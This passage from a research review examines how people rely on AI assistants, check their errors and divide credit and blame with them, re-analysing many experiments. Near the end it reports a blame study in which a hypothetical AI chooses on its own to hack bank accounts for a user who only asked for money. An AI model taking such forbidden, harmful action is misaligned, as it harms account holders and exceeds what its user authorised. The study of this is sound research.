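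*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's accuracy on law-school problems is fixed at 60 percent. It measures separately how often people agree with the AI's right predictions and how often they recover from its wrong ones. Someone who accepts every prediction scores well on agreement but badly on recovery, and someone who distrusts every prediction does the reverse. Using both measures could help show how self-extension affects checking. If it only made people accept more predictions, whether right or wrong, that would look like higher trust. If people also became worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, that would point to a loss of scrutiny.

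In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw recommends giving participants a live chatbot they can ignore instead of a hypothetical AI answer. This seems even more important in studies of self-extension, since nobody is likely to feel that a hypothetical answer is part of them.

### Borrowed confidence

People sometimes seem to adopt an AI's confidence as well as its answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. Their confidence stayed high after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

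This resembles self-expansion, in which people come to see another's abilities as part of themselves. But a confident colleague might have the same influence, and people don't usually feel that a colleague is part of them. Participants might also just keep using the confidence scale the way they had learned to.

The law-school experiment gives some evidence against the stronger interpretation. Before starting, participants estimated that they would solve 11.64 of the 20 problems without AI. After working through all 20 with ChatGPT, they estimated that they would have solved 11.61 without it, while their average estimate of what ChatGPT could solve alone rose from 16.5 to 17.7. The ChatGPT estimates vary so much that a few people must have entered numbers above 20, but two of the four performance groups had plausible spreads both times, and their averages rose too. Participants thought highly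 of the AI and kept its ability separate from their own. They probably overrated their joint score mainly because they overrated ChatGPT.

That agrees with the earlier finding that looking things up through a digital agent didn't raise people's ratings of their own ability, though all of these experiments were short.

Borrowed confidence would be better evidence that people treat an assistant as part of themselves if it carried over to work they did without the assistant, and if it were stronger after using an assistant that felt like part of them than after using an equally confident and accurate one that felt separate. Even both results together would not show that people check less.

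### When models improve unevenly

Both the puzzle and the law-school experiments used GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. Shaw and Nave also had their chatbot give wrong answers about half the time, on puzzles that the best models of 2026 almost always solve. Someone who accepted such a model's answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle without thinking would rarely be wrong.

Surrender could pay even with a much worse model. In the first experiment, people solved 31.5 percent of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong and 71.0 percent when it was right. If they behaved in the same way at every level of reliability and the chatbot were right a fraction *p* of the time, then

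expected accuracy = 31.5% + *p* × 39.5%

This exceeds the 45.8 percent that people managed alone whenever the chatbot is right more than about 36 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational and may be the best policy when the system is better than the person.

Higher average reliability doesn't remove the need to check, because errors cluster in particular kinds of work. Suppose a newer assistant produces 1,000 figures. It gets 0.2 percent of 900 routine figures wrong, and 10 percent of the 100 that it reads from scanned tables. The overall error rate is about 1.2 percent, just below the 1.25 percent at which the consultant's $5 check becomes worth its cost, so a consultant who relied on the average would check nothing. But checking a figure from a scanned table saves $40 on average, while checking a routine one saves 80 cents, so the consultant should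 check only the 100 scanned figures. When a model's reliability varies by task, its overall error rate is a poor guide to whether someone is checking too little.

Errors may also be harder to catch when they are rarer. For example, one assistant might get 50 of 1,000 figures wrong and another only 10, with a consultant checking 60 percent of the figures in both cases. With the first assistant, the consultant catches 80 percent of the errors in the figures checked, so 26 errors reach the client. With the second, the consultant has grown used to finding nothing and catches only 33 percent of those errors, so eight reach the client. The client is better off overall, but receives 80 percent of the second assistant's errors, compared with 52 percent of the first's.

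Updating a model can also change the kinds of errors it makes. After a year, the consultant may have learned that the assistant misreads scanned tables, and so check those figures carefully. If an update fixes that problem but introduces errors in currency conversions, the consultant may keep checking the tables and miss the new errors. Self-extension could make this worse if people are slower to notice changes in something that feels like part of them. Researchers could test this by switching an assistant's errors from one kind of figure to another halfway through an experiment and measuring how long people take to start checking the new kind.

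## Experiments that change how close a machine feels to the self

Few of the experiments so far tried to change how close people felt to a machine. Some researchers have done this by letting people use a robot they had built themselves, by introducing an assistant as a partner, or by having an AI base its choices on a person's own data. They assigned people to conditions at random, so later differences between the groups probably come from the conditions. Several of these researchers then asked people who was responsible for a result, but hardly any gave them an error to find.

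### Using a robot one has built

In *I Am My Robot*, Groom, Takayama and colleagues (2009) had 56 students build a Lego robot and then play a game with one. Some students believed they were using the robot they had built, and others believed someone else had built theirs. Everyone had done some building, so building alone can't explain a difference between the groups. The researchers measured self-extension by how much the traits students attributed to themselves overlapped with those they attributed to the robot.

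In *Three Essays on Consumer Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Huang (2021) found that students who thought they had built their robot showed more overlap between themselves and the robot. They also felt more attached to it, expected to feel worse if someone destroyed it, and preferred its personality. That preference complicates the overlap result, because most people rate themselves favorably, and a student who was merely fond of the robot would rate it favorably too.

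The students also rated how much control the robot had. Those who thought they had built it gave it 2.60 on a ten-point scale, and the others gave it 3.59. This would fit the idea that people treat the actions of an extension of themselves as their own. But the index combined control with responsibility, so it can't distinguish students who thought they were steering from those who thought they were at fault.

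The printed statistics for this difference are also inconsistent. The paper reports F(1,52) = 1.66 and a *p*-value below 0.08, but an F of 1.66 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.20, and a *p*-value of 0.08 would need an F of about 3.2. Neither *p*-value reaches the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

The robot's shape also mattered, as students showed less overlap with robots that looked like people than with those that looked like cars. A human shape may make a robot seem like a separate character with its own mind. Hamilton and colleagues' finding is consistent with this, since a humanized digital agent seemed to lower people's ratings of their own cognitive ability. People might therefore like an assistant with a name, a face and a chatty manner, yet feel that it is less a part of them than a plain text box is.

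### Introducing an assistant as a partner or a servant

Huang ran four experiments with an imaginary virtual assistant called Q. In the first, 129 people read a description of Q and a matching sample conversation, which presented Q as either a partner that would work with them or a servant that would work for them. They wrote a few lines about how Q could play that role, then picked one of seven pairs of overlapping circles to describe their relationship with it. The partner group picked more overlap on average (5.00) than the servant group (4.37).

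The two groups rated Q almost equally competent (5.51 and 5.46) and humanlike (4.89 and 4.80). This is close to a good test, because the framing changed closeness but not how able the assistant seemed. But Huang didn't measure liking or trust, and people probably like partners more than servants.

It is also unclear what the circles measured. People who had never used Q, and had just read that it was their servant, still placed themselves slightly past the middle of the scale. *AI-Mediated Self* uses similar circles to classify relationships with AI, and reserves the far end, "merged", for cases where the boundary between person and AI dissolves, such as AI clones that act in someone's place. Reading a description of an assistant doesn't create that kind of relationship, so the scores in Huang's experiment probably reflect something milder, such as expecting to get on well with Q.

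In the second experiment, 239 people imagined moving to a new town and asking Q to find them an apartment. Q did the whole search without their input. Some people then read that they were very satisfied with one of the apartments, and others read that all the apartments were very disappointing. Everyone rated the statements "I am responsible for the outcome" and "Q is responsible for the outcome" from 1 to 7.

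| Average rating | Q as partner | Q as servant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap with Q, before people learned the outcome | 4.80 | 4.06 |
| Own responsibility after a failure | 5.19 | 4.23 |
| Q's responsibility after a success | 6.00 | 4.90 |

The partner group took on extra blame for a failure, but the framing made no reliable difference to how much people blamed Q or how much credit they took for a success.

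People in both groups arguably bore a little responsibility for choosing to use Q, but that choice, the search and the disappointing apartments were the same for everyone, so the two groups should have blamed themselves equally. Either the partner group blamed themselves too much on average or the servant group blamed themselves too little. The first is more likely, because the partner group had contributed nothing to the search and had no way to improve it.

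A single statement is weak evidence for this conclusion, however. "I am responsible for the outcome" can mean that I caused it, that I deserve criticism for it, or that finding somewhere to live is still my job. A partnership might make people think more of the third meaning without making them feel guilty.

### Does felt overlap explain the self-blame?

Huang estimated how much of the framing's effect was due to the overlap measured by the circles. For self-blame after a failure, overlap accounted for an estimated 0.17 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.40) of the 0.96-point difference between the groups, or about 18 percent. For credit given to Q after a success, it accounted for an estimated 0.40 of 1.10 points, or about 36 percent.

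Most of the effect therefore came from something other than the overlap that the circles measured. One possible cause is the wording. Participants in the partner group had read that Q worked *with* them and had written about how it could do so. Some may have assumed that they had played a part in the search, even though the scenario gave them none. They could make this mistake without feeling that Q was part of them.

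Even the share of the effect attributed to the overlap between the circles is uncertain. Huang randomly assigned the framing but not the overlap, and people who readily choose overlapping circles may also readily accept blame. The study is stronger because participants chose their circles before they learned how the search had gone.

The results after a success fit friendship better than self-extension. If Q felt like part of the participants, its success should have felt like theirs and they should have taken more credit, but they gave the credit to Q. Huang draws on research by Sedikides and colleagues in which close friends who worked together didn't credit themselves more than their partner for a success or blame their partner more than themselves for a failure. A generous friend accepts blame and gives praise, but people don't usually praise their own memory when they recall an address.

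The pattern seems fairly robust. In a third experiment, with 201 people and the same apartment story, the partner group again blamed themselves more for a failure (5.06 against 4.26) and gave Q more credit for a success (5.84 against 4.98). But both experiments used the same imaginary assistant, and the framing was mild. In the second experiment, the framing explained about 4 percent of the variation in overlap, and the partner group still rated Q as a servant at 5.02 out of 7 on average.

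The same shift toward self-blame would bring the consultant whose report gave the wrong growth rate closer to the truth, because the consultant could have opened the source table. Q's users had no similar way to check. Huang's experiments included no failure that the user could have prevented, so they don't show whether closeness makes people judge their own part more accurately or just makes them readier to apologize.

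### Giving up on a partner that fails

In Huang's third experiment, the partner group was less willing than the other group to keep using Q after a search had gone badly, at 4.46 against 5.16. When the search had gone well, the two groups were about equally willing. Huang had expected the partner group to be more willing after a failure, because people would be more forgiving of a partner.

In a fourth experiment, designed to find the reason, 137 people imagined that Q had booked a restaurant for a friend's birthday and that the evening was a disaster. The partner group was again less willing to use Q afterwards (3.99 against 4.72) and was also less confident in its ability to use AI successfully (4.84 against 5.44). Lower confidence explained an estimated 0.47 of the 0.73-point difference in willingness. Huang concludes that people take a partner's failure as their own and begin to doubt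 themselves.

The two questionnaires overlap, which probably inflates that figure. One asked whether people were confident that they would "still be able to successfully interact with AI", and the other asked whether they intended to continue interacting with Q. Someone who was fed up with Q might score low on both without having lost confidence in their own abilities.

On average, people became warier of a close assistant after it made an error. This is evidence against one way self-extension could weaken vigilance, which is by leading people to excuse the error as a slip. But people who want to avoid an assistant don't necessarily check its work when they use it. A consultant who decides "I'm no good with these tools" learns nothing about how the assistant handles scanned tables, and may go back to using its figures unchecked as soon as a deadline makes it hard to avoid.

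Huang's thesis treated self-blame as a benefit, because customers who blame themselves are easier on the company. The published version, *Falling out with AI-buddies* (Huang, Laporte and colleagues, 2025), counts it among the adverse effects of the partner role. It also reports that drawing attention to the AI's ability to learn reduced the harm that a partner relationship does after a failure.

That remedy helps companies keep customers, and it may help people who blame themselves without reason. But it could be bad for vigilance, because an assistant's general ability to learn doesn't show that it has stopped making a particular error. If the consultant hears only that the assistant improves with experience, they may go back to using it without checking any more tables than before.

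### Credit, blame and the ability to step in

Q's users had nothing to do, so Huang couldn't examine how closeness combines with control. In *Service Robots*, Jörling, Böhm and Paluch (2019) varied control in experiments where people imagined encounters with robots. When a robot acted more autonomously, people felt they had less control over it and took less responsibility for good outcomes, but no less for bad ones.

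Psychological ownership appeared to explain the difference. People who felt the robot was theirs accepted a high level of responsibility for bad outcomes, regardless of how much control they thought they had. This is almost the reverse of self-serving attribution, in which people take credit for successes but deny responsibility for failures.

Ownership can produce this pattern without self-extension. People hold a dog's owner responsible when the dog bites someone, and the owner may agree, without anyone thinking the dog is part of the owner. Accepting responsibility as an owner may also be reasonable, because owners choose what to buy, where to use it and how well to maintain it. A high rating is therefore not necessarily an error, but it would be one if people blamed themselves as much for a hidden manufacturing defect as for a fault they had been warned about.

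Jörling and colleagues also gave some people the option of interrupting the robot. This raised their sense of control and of responsibility for good outcomes, but not for bad ones. If responsibility depends on who could have prevented a failure, a stop button should add most to responsibility for bad outcomes. People may already have been accepting so much blame that the option could add little. If not, they overlooked the main moral consequence of being able to step in, which is that doing nothing becomes a choice. The consultant could likewise have stepped in at any time before the report was sent.

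### Keeping quiet about a failure

Someone who takes an assistant's failure personally might tell fewer people about it. Huang and Matthew Philp tested this in a separate set of experiments. People imagined that a travel, investment or meal service had let them down, then rated how willing they were to criticize the company and warn their friends against using it. In most comparisons, the service's choices came from either a human employee or an AI that had predicted the customer's preferences from their past behavior.

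| Imagined service | People judging a failure | Willingness to complain: AI using own data | Willingness to complain: comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | 123 | 5.41 | 6.18 (human employee) |
| Investment | 115 | 4.21 | 4.93 (human employee) |
| Meals | 117 | 4.27 | 4.83 (human employee) |
| Travel, second experiment | 100 | 4.37 | 5.20 (human employee) |
| Travel, third experiment | 94 | 4.32 | 5.21 (AI using other customers' data) |

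In the second travel experiment, people let down by the AI were less willing to complain than people let down by the employee. But the two groups were about equally dissatisfied, and there was no reliable difference in how far they held the company responsible.

The comparison between two AIs is the most useful, because any general reluctance to criticize software should affect both. Participants rated whether the AI "reflects part of me and who I am" and whether they felt personally connected to it. The first rating comes closer to measuring self-extension than most measures in this research. After a failure, the AI that used people's own data scored higher on the two ratings combined (2.45 against 1.74), but both averages were near the bottom of a seven-point scale, so the typical participant felt little connection to either AI.

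Huang explains the silence as a way of protecting one's image, since criticizing an AI that reflects your tastes can feel like criticizing yourself. More simply, people may have been less willing to warn their friends because the warning was less relevant to those friends. If an AI planned your trip from your own travel history, its failure is weak evidence of how it would serve a friend with a different history, but if it used everyone's data, your friend should expect the same treatment.

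The statistical test doesn't rule this out. It found that felt connection linked the trip's outcome to complaints for the AI that used people's own data, but it didn't address whether connection explained the gap in complaints between the two AIs.

The connection ratings bear on an idea from the theoretical arguments, that people might stop treating an assistant as part of themselves once it fails. People who read about a successful trip rated their connection to the AI that used their own data at 3.73, while those who read about a disaster rated it at 2.45. For the other AI, the drop from 2.03 to 1.74 was too small to be reliable. People may have distanced themselves from the failure, or they may have judged accurately that an AI that picks hotels they hate doesn't know them well.

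### What silence could mean for error reporting

If closeness does make people keep quiet about an assistant's faults, other users could suffer. Suppose 20 consultants at a firm each notice that their assistant misreads scanned tables, and each has a 10 percent chance of telling the others. The chance that at least one speaks up is about 88 percent. If closeness halved each person's chance to 5 percent, that would fall to about 64 percent. If only three consultants had noticed, it would fall from 27 to 14 percent. The proportional drop is larger for faults that fewer people notice.

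Closeness may, however, encourage people to report faults to someone who can fix them, which is different from complaining to friends. In *Contribute to MY IT Service*, Zou, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied algorithm-driven services such as Spotify and Duolingo and found that psychological ownership helps explain why users make voluntary contributions beyond ordinary use. Warwick Business School's *How apps keep hold of people's attention* gives the example of answering questions in a user forum. Another example is giving feedback to the provider.

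*Contribute to MY IT Service* describes users as building an "extended self" together with an algorithm that has no face or avatar. This fits the finding that the students extended themselves more into robots that didn't look human. But the study is mainly about ownership, so it is better evidence about people who feel that a service is "mine" than about people who feel it is "part of me". Its users were also contributing to a service they wanted to keep and had nothing to be ashamed of, whereas the consultant would have to admit to sending a client a wrong figure.

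Feeling close to an AI assistant might therefore change whom people tell about its errors. A consultant who identifies with the assistant might send its developer a detailed bug report but say nothing to colleagues or the client. Developers would then hear about more faults, while the people exposed to those faults would hear about fewer. To test this, an experimenter could let people discover a real error and offer them both a private feedback form and a way to message other users. The experimenter would need to count both kinds of report, because either count alone would be misleading.

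### Naming an assistant and believing it

People have less reason to check an assistant that seems more credible. In *Psychological Ownership as a Boundary Condition in AI Recommendation* (2026), people imagined shopping with advice from a human, an AI, or an AI they had named. They rated the unnamed AI 0.94 points less credible than the human on a seven-point scale. Naming the AI reduced that gap by about a quarter.

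A name doesn't affect whether advice is right, so any credibility it adds is unearned. The size of the effect is doubtful, though, because the researchers excluded people who had rushed the naming task or entered an invalid name, and only the naming group could be excluded for these reasons. This removed 91 of the remaining 801 participants, or about a third of the naming group if the three groups started out equal in size.

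The excluded names included generic labels for artificial systems. Someone who calls the agent "robot" may want to keep it at a distance. Removing such people only from the naming group could have raised that group's average even if naming had no effect.

A second experiment, with 766 people in the analysis, used a stronger version in which participants named an AI agent and described the appearance, personality and tone they wanted it to have. This raised their sense of ownership. Among people with low or moderate feelings of ownership, the customized agent seemed more credible than the standard one, by 0.67 and 0.43 points respectively. Among those with strong feelings of ownership, the difference was not reliable.

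The paper suggests that people with strong feelings of ownership had already begun to judge the agent as part of themselves, so customizing it had no further effect. Its ownership questions don't test this, because they covered whether the agent felt owned, belonged to the person and was "mine", but not whether it was part of the person. Customizing also changed how much ownership people felt, so people with equal feelings of ownership in the two groups are different kinds of people. Those who feel that a standard shopping agent is very much theirs may be enthusiasts who find every AI credible.

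Customizing an assistant can also be a way of keeping it separate from oneself. In *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a study of people who customize social AI, some participants spoke of shaping "my AI" and felt more attached to it afterwards. Others insisted that it was still only a tool they had made more convenient. The paper raises the concern that people who want a warmer AI that mirrors them might miss its errors, but this concern is not based on a count of missed errors.

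### Studies that count errors

Apart from the robot game, the experiments on blame and complaints had people imagine an assistant, a service or a robot. Such scenarios are a poor way to create self-extension because they can't give people the habit of turning to the machine. The consultant's closeness to the assistant comes from a year of working with it, and may be strongest during the work itself. The scenarios also disclosed the failure, so nobody had to notice it. Q's users, for example, learned at once that the apartments were disappointing.

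*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) measured how people used an AI's actual suggestions. People who felt more related to the AI overrelied on it more often (r = 0.22), but they also made more accurate decisions (r = 0.26). Relatedness accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in overreliance.

Both results would follow if these people accepted more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The relatedness questions also covered trust, so trust alone might produce both correlations. The researchers had not assigned people to feel close to the AI, so some may have warmed to it because its advice had visibly helped them.

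Emma Wiles and colleagues came much nearer to an experiment on vigilance. Their registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, listed error detection in advance as an outcome. According to *Success* magazine, 1,261 managers and executives received five documents with planted errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. They read that the documents came from an unnamed AI tool, a human colleague called Alex, or an AI team member called Alex-3. The researchers counted 813 responses as reliable.

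Across the whole sample, it made little difference whether the AI was described as a team member or a tool. But 23 percent of the managers worked for organizations that already put AI agents on the organization chart, and this group caught 16 percent fewer errors when the documents came from the AI team member than when they came from the tool. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that these managers also shifted accountability away from themselves and toward the AI.

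The precise percentage makes the result look more certain than it is. If such organizations supplied the same share of the reliable responses, the group had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each framing. Employers that put AI on the chart may also differ in other ways, such as how heavily they rely on it.

The same managers asked for an additional review 44 percent more often. Whether that makes up for their own lapses depends on how common such requests already were. Suppose managers normally catch half of the errors, and a second reviewer catches half of the rest. If requests rose from 25 to 36 percent of documents, the share of uncaught errors would still rise, from about 44 to 48 percent. If requests rose from 50 to 72 percent, the share would stay at about 37 percent, but the extra reviews would take a lot of a second person's time.

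An AI employee is someone else, so this experiment, if anything, made AI feel less like part of the managers. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says that people who draft an email with ChatGPT tend to read it through because "it has my name at the bottom". On that view, managers check a tool's output because they regard it as their own work, and they stop seeing it that way when they treat the AI as a colleague. This would support the claim that people take more care when they treat AI as part of themselves.

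But separateness can't be the whole explanation. Managers checked most carefully when they believed a human had done the work, and a human colleague is at least as separate from them as Alex-3. Wiles suggests that managers assume their organization wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee, though they could assume the same about Alex. Managers may expect people to make more mistakes than software, or may know from experience what human mistakes look like.

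The experiment also lacked the condition that matters most for self-extension, in which managers review their own drafts, written with an assistant they have used for months. Adding it would separate the feeling of putting one's name to a text from the feeling that the software behind it is part of oneself, which Wiles's email example combines. If managers caught more errors in drafts that carried their name, whichever assistant had written them, then signing the work would be what keeps people careful. If they caught fewer errors in drafts from their own long-used assistant than in drafts from an equally accurate unfamiliar one, then closeness to the assistant would be reducing that care.

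## Experiments on credit and blame between people and AI

People share credit and blame unevenly even with machines they regard as entirely separate from themselves. If self-extension leads people to misassign responsibility, it must change these ordinary patterns. The experiments that found the patterns did not vary self-extension, so they can't test whether it has this effect, but they show how people assign credit and blame without it.

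### Two explanations of self-serving attribution

Psychologists have two main explanations for self-serving attribution, in which people take credit for success but blame something else for failure. Some think it protects people's self-worth. Others think it follows from ordinary reasoning: people expect to succeed when they try, so they see success as the result of their effort and failure as a sign that something interfered.

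Ordinary reasoning from mistaken beliefs about error rates can strongly bias a person toward blaming an AI, even if they aren't looking for an excuse. Suppose the consultant and the assistant each enter half of the figures in a report. The consultant believes their own error rate is 1 percent and the assistant's is 3 percent. If the client finds an error and nobody knows who made it, the consultant will put the chance that it was the assistant at 75 percent. If both error rates are actually 2 percent, the chance is 50 percent.

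If people shift blame to protect their self-worth, blaming an assistant that feels like part of them should bring little relief. They would have to blame something further away, such as the developer, or stop feeling that the assistant is part of them. If people only reason from expectations, treating the assistant as part of themselves should matter only if it changes how reliable they think they and the assistant are. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by asking an observer who has the same beliefs about both error rates but no self-worth to protect. The observer should reach the same 75 percent.

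### Robots, computers and a phone app

In *Users taking the blame?* (Meyer, Schwede and colleagues, 2023), 325 people imagined describing their symptoms to a robot at a doctor's office. The robot either gave a diagnosis, said it couldn't, or failed and passed them to a human doctor, who gave the same diagnosis. On a seven-point scale, people rated their own responsibility for the outcome at 3.95 after a success and 2.61 after a failure. The gap was similar (3.65 against 2.07) in a second experiment, in which 249 people imagined asking a robot at a dermatologist's office to recommend a treatment.

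In the second experiment, people blamed the firm more than the robot for a failure. They rated the firm's responsibility at 4.61 after a success and 5.66 after a failure, while the robot's ratings differed little (4.63 and 5.03). Meyer and colleagues added this analysis afterwards and had the data for only one experiment. But blaming the firm seems reasonable, since a medical practice chooses whether to use a robot with its patients.

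The gap between credit and blame doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Patients described their symptoms in every version and could do nothing about a robot that failed, so the low blame they gave themselves after a failure was probably accurate. If they misjudged anything, they took too much credit for a success, though they still rated themselves just below the middle of the scale.

When a human doctor corrected the failure, people's ratings of their own responsibility rose again, to 3.14 and 2.79. They had done nothing more, so they seem to have judged their responsibility by the outcome. This fits both explanations of self-serving attribution, because a good outcome is flattering and is also what patients expect.

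Some participants saw a robot with a friendly face and greeting, and others saw one that looked more like an efficient machine. On average, people took about 0.4 points more responsibility with the friendly robot. After a failure that nobody corrected, however, the difference was only 0.3 points in each experiment and wasn't reliable in either. The friendly design therefore had a smaller effect than Huang's description of an assistant as a partner, which raised self-blame after a failure by almost one point.

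Youngme Moon (2003), in *Don't Blame the Computer*, found that people who had shared intimate information with a computer were more willing to credit it for a good purchase and to accept responsibility for a bad one. This result, like the reactions to Huang's partner assistant, fits friendship better than self-extension.

In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar studied people who had just worked with a machine, rather than asking about imagined robots or past purchases. They sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app introduced as an intelligent teammate, then told each student that they had ranked either first or 68th out of 74. The ranks were made up and assigned at random, so the winners had on average contributed no more than the losers. The difference between winners and losers in how much control they said they had had fell just short of significance (*p* =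 0.06). The two groups did not differ reliably in how far they thought the app had acted deliberately.

With so few students, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about one standard deviation. Its questions were also about control and intention, and someone can feel in control of a game without accepting blame for losing it. The result is too uncertain to be evidence for or against self-serving attribution.

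### Students who followed wrong advice

*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) reports a larger experiment that used real AI advice. In it, 342 undergraduates in China answered 24 multiple-choice problems on logic, data and the credibility of sources. A third of the students worked alone. The rest chose an answer, consulted ChatGPT and then gave a final answer. Half of this second group also had to answer three short questions before their final answer, such as what would make them reject the advice. ChatGPT was correct about two-thirds of the time.

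Students who used ChatGPT without the extra questions were more confident than those who worked alone (76.1 against 68.4 out of 100) and more accurate (72.4 against 65.8 percent). Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 2.6 for those who worked alone, so most of the added confidence was justified.

After learning whether each answer was right, students rated how far the outcome was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. Ren averaged the first two ratings as "own" causes and the others as "outside" causes, then calculated

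bias = ½ × [(own − outside, after right answers) + (outside − own, after wrong answers)]

The index, which can range from −6 to 6, averaged 0.42 among students who used ChatGPT freely and 0.21 among those who answered the extra questions, so the self-serving tilt was small in both groups. Students without AI had no advice to credit or blame. Because there is no valid figure for them, the experiment can't show that using AI made people more self-serving.

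Even the difference in blame between the two ChatGPT groups may reflect the real source of their errors rather than a bias. Students who used ChatGPT freely blamed its advice more, but they also accepted 62.4 percent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 39.7 percent in the other group. These rates and each group's accuracy imply that about 76 percent of the first group's wrong answers matched ChatGPT's advice, compared with about 53 percent of the second group's.

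This estimate is rough because some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The first group's accuracy and its acceptance of wrong advice imply that at least 80 percent of its final answers matched ChatGPT's, but the paper reports 59 percent. In any case, people can attribute an error to wrong advice and still accept responsibility for following it. The consultant could truthfully say that the assistant produced the 13 percent figure and also admit that they should have opened the source table.

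### A tool that shares responsibility

People outside a situation have no self-worth to protect, so their judgments help show how much of the pattern comes from self-protection. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The system was either switched on or inactive, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the system on separate scales from −100 to 100.

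After a crash, people rated the AI 47 points more responsible if it had been active, and the driver 28 points less responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the AI. When the driver avoided a crash, people rated an active AI about as responsible as the driver. They rated the active AI 86 points more responsible for the good outcome than for the bad one, whereas the driver's rating hardly depended on the outcome. Whether the AI spoke or vibrated the steering wheel made no difference.

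Participants nevertheless described the AI as a tool. People can therefore see an AI as a tool and still blame it, rather than hold its user responsible for everything it does. Asking people whether AI is a tool or a teammate can't substitute for asking them about blame.

The uneven credit may be reasonable. An AI whose warning prevents a crash has clearly helped, so people may have given it credit. If the driver fails to act on the warning, the AI has still worked as intended, and people may not have blamed it for the driver's mistake.

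In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues described a warning system without AI and used only stories that ended in a crash. Participants did not hold the system more responsible when it was switched on. They rated the driver 17 points less responsible, but this drop was not statistically reliable in the main model, although the confidence interval for the raw difference excluded zero. With AI, the driver's rating had fallen by 28 points, so it isn't clear that AI reduces drivers' blame much more than an ordinary warning system does. There is much stronger evidence that people hold the AI responsible but not the ordinary system.

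### Blaming the human in a team with AI

People seem to shift responsibility toward the person when a person and an AI work as a team. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants read about two partners who processed bank loans. An audit found that the team had made an error, but not which partner was at fault. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between a human employee and their partner, who was either another human or an AI.

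| Error | Participants | Person judged | Share with AI partner | Share with human partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminatory lending | 302 | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified client finances | 602, with the next row | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers | 602, with the previous row | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans that clients couldn't repay | 296 | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
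| Discriminatory lending | 601, with the next row | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Discriminatory lending | 601, with the previous row | An employee called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The human's share was higher with an AI partner every time, by 7 to about 14 points. (The largest gap is either 13.2 or 14.2, because the paper gives two slightly different averages.) It made little difference whether the error was serious or just created extra paperwork.

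Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy. People think an AI works within limits set by its designers and the organization, so the human seems to be the one who could have acted differently. In the experiment with 602 people, an AI partner raised the human's share by 12.2 points, and ratings of the partners' autonomy accounted for an estimated 5.3 of those points. Whether people thought the partner had a mind did not explain the effect, and neither did feeling that AI threatened their self-worth.

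The support for the autonomy explanation is only moderate, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, and on similar sliders. Someone who had just blamed the human might have rated the human as more autonomous to be consistent.

The sliders may also have created part of the effect. When nobody knows which of two human colleagues made a mistake, dividing the blame equally is an obvious compromise, and most people stayed fairly close to it. People disagreed much more about how to divide blame between a human and an AI. In the falsification story, the standard deviation of their answers was 22.7 points, compared with 10.8 for two humans. They also couldn't assign anything to the bank or the developer, so someone who considered the AI a product may have had no one to blame but the human.

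The paper's figures point to a more modest effect than it claims. It argues that the effect is strong enough to override self-serving attribution, but people went easier on themselves by about as much with an AI partner as with a human one. They gave themselves 8.5 points less responsibility than they gave Jo when the partner was an AI, and 9.8 points less when the partner was human. The AI raised everyone's share by a similar amount. In the first experiment, people gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility.

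All four experiments used imagined bank loans, and none was preregistered. None included successes, so they couldn't measure the difference between credit and blame. The stories didn't establish whether the human could have caught the error, so the experiments can't show whether a share of 56 or 64 was too high.

### Who chose the harmful action

People can also blame AI more than its user. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI that hacked bank accounts. When the user had told it to make money by hacking, people rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI chose to hack, the user's rating was 49.7 and the AI's 73.7. Ratings changed little more when the AI had also chosen the goal.

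This fits the autonomy explanation, since people blamed whoever chose the harmful action. In the loan experiments, people didn't know who had made that choice and may have assumed it was the human. But they also judged humans more harshly than AIs for the same choice. When an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack, participants rated the person's blame at about 94, about 20 points higher than they rated the AI's when the roles were reversed.

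Carro and Lagnado then added a developer who had neglected safety tests or ignored their results. People rated the user as less of a cause than before, especially if the user had not asked for hacking, but rated the AI about the same. An experiment that leaves out the developer may therefore exaggerate how responsible people think the user is. The consultant's case resembles the one in which the user set only the goal, except that nobody chose to do harm. People may judge a wrong growth rate differently from hacking because it looks like a slip, while hacking seems deliberate.

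### Where fault goes when AI cannot bear it

Courts can't make an AI system pay damages, so a juror who blames one has to decide what to do with that blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 199 American mock jurors two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI isn't a legal person, and divided the fault again among the other three.

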